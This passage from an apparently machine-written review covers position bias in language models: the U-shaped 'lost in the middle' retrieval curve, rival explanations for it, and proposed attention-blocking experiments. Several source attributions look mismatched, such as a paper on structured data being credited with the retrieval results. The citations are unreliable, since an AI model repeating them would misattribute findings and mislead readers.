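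In all three failing models, the wrong answer took hold at a feed-forward block 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network. Switching off this block in Llama-3.2-1B changed some of the wrong answers but corrected none. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, putting commas between the words produced the right count.

These errors therefore seem to occur after the information has arrived, by whatever path. However, the probe's prompts differed only in list length, so the probe may have detected prompt length rather than a count. The lists also had at most 15 words, too few to test the collapse that Barbero and colleagues measured at about 50 digits.

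### The U-shaped retrieval curve

Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. The same pattern appeared when models had to find the value for a given key in a list of key-value pairs. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3 and the open models MPT-30B and LongChat-13B.

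The U-shape persists in newer models, but it is much shallower. According to Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle. They ran a similar test with 20 documents, placing the relevant one at five different positions, with 500 questions per language. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the best and worst positions, without a reasoning mode:

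| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

For GPT-5.2 in English, the difference is only about ten questions out of 500. Chance alone would produce some difference between the best and worst of five positions. The irrelevant documents were also chosen at random, which makes them easier to rule out than search results on the same subject. The contrast with GPT-3.5 may therefore be partly due to an easier test.

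The curves of the two DeepSeek models were even flatter with reasoning switched on. Li and colleagues found that reasoning often helped DeepSeek-V3.2 compare conflicting documents or pick out the most relevant one. Reasoning also provides another indirect route, because the model can restate information from the middle of the prompt in its reasoning text and then attend to that text near the end.

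Position may matter even less in practical search systems. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes earlier work in which positional bias was marginal in these systems, because misleading passages are as likely as relevant ones to occupy the favoured positions.

### Rival explanations for the curve

Researchers who explain the curve by the architecture disagree on how much of it the architecture explains. Barbero and colleagues attribute only the advantage of early tokens to the number of paths. They suggest that models learn to favour recent tokens because these usually help most in predicting the next word. Chowdhury attributes both ends to the architecture and calls the weak middle a "structural inevitability". But the recent peak widens during training from the last token alone to a much longer stretch, which supports Barbero and colleagues on this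 point. The small differences in accuracy between positions in GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B also show that a causal mask does not force a large loss in the middle.

*The Cost of Context* (2026) summarises another account, in which the causal mask gives early tokens their advantage and positional encodings that weaken attention with distance give late tokens theirs. This is plausible for ALiBi, but rotary encoding has almost no such effect before training, so a model that uses it would have to learn the preference for recent tokens.

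The curve could also come from direct attention alone. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites work suggesting that tokens at both ends of a prompt attract more attention regardless of relevance, and that the lower layers largely determine which positions benefit. In that case, the model would use a document in the middle less well because it attends to it less, however many relays the document has.

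Training data can produce the same curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the first task tended to start with the beginning of the list, although their training answers were in random order. Models trained on the second favoured the end. When trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled the two ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything but started its answers from either end.

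On the whole-list task, a recurrent network also favoured the beginning, while T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, did not. A recurrent network has no attention paths whose number grows with distance, so processing text in one direction may be enough to favour early items.

When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention sinks, the preference for the beginning disappeared and recall of the whole list worsened, but recall of the last few items did not. If the preference came from diffuse mixing along indirect paths, disrupting sinks should have strengthened it, because sinks reduce mixing. The result counts against that explanation, unless the intervention also stopped the affected heads from moving other information.

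The shape of the curve also depends on the task and the length of the input. Li and colleagues found that models usually did best on multiple-choice tests when the correct answer was the first option, but they did not find the rise at the end that they saw with documents. Veseli and colleagues (2025) reported that position bias shifts as inputs approach the limit of the context window. The path formula for untrained networks includes the length of the text and the number of layers but not the size of the context window, so a shift tied to that limit would suggest that the cause is training or the way the positional encoding behaves at long distances.

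### How to separate the paths

Moving a document changes its distance from the question, the number of tokens that can relay its content and the amount of earlier text its own tokens can attend to, all at the same time. It may also change how much direct attention the document gets. The passkey tests of the rewired models have the same limitation.

Two models can therefore have the same retrieval curve for different reasons. Suppose the influence of a document on the answer, in arbitrary units, is as follows:

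| | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, direct paths | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Model A, indirect paths | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, direct paths | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Model B, indirect paths | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Both models have totals of 6, 2 and 6, so moving the document cannot distinguish them. Blocking attention from the answer position to the document would distinguish them, because model A would lose most of its advantage for a document at the beginning and model B would keep it.

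A test on a real model would keep the prompt the same and block different attention links at each document position. One run would block attention from the answer position to the relevant document, another would block attention from the other documents to the relevant one, and a third would block both. The question tokens need a separate run because they come after the documents and can also relay information. Blocking links to an irrelevant document of the same length would be a control.

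If indirect paths through the other documents cause the early advantage, blocking those documents' attention to the relevant document should reduce performance most when the relevant document comes first, flattening that end of the curve. If direct attention causes the advantage, this block should make little difference, but blocking the answer position's attention to the relevant document should remove the advantage.

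An experimenter can also vary distance and the number of relays separately, because rotary encoding uses position numbers that can be assigned independently of token order. The experimenter could insert more text after the relevant document without increasing the document's numerical distance from the question. This would increase only the number of possible relays and the competition for attention. Blocking the inserted text from attending to the document would then remove the new relays but keep the competition.

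One could test the role of training by training two copies of a model, one on ordinary data and one on data where the relevant information is often in the middle of the context. Chowdhury proposes the second kind of training as a possible remedy for weak retrieval from the middle. Repeating the blocking experiment on both copies would show whether the second had learned to attend directly to the middle or to make better use of relays.
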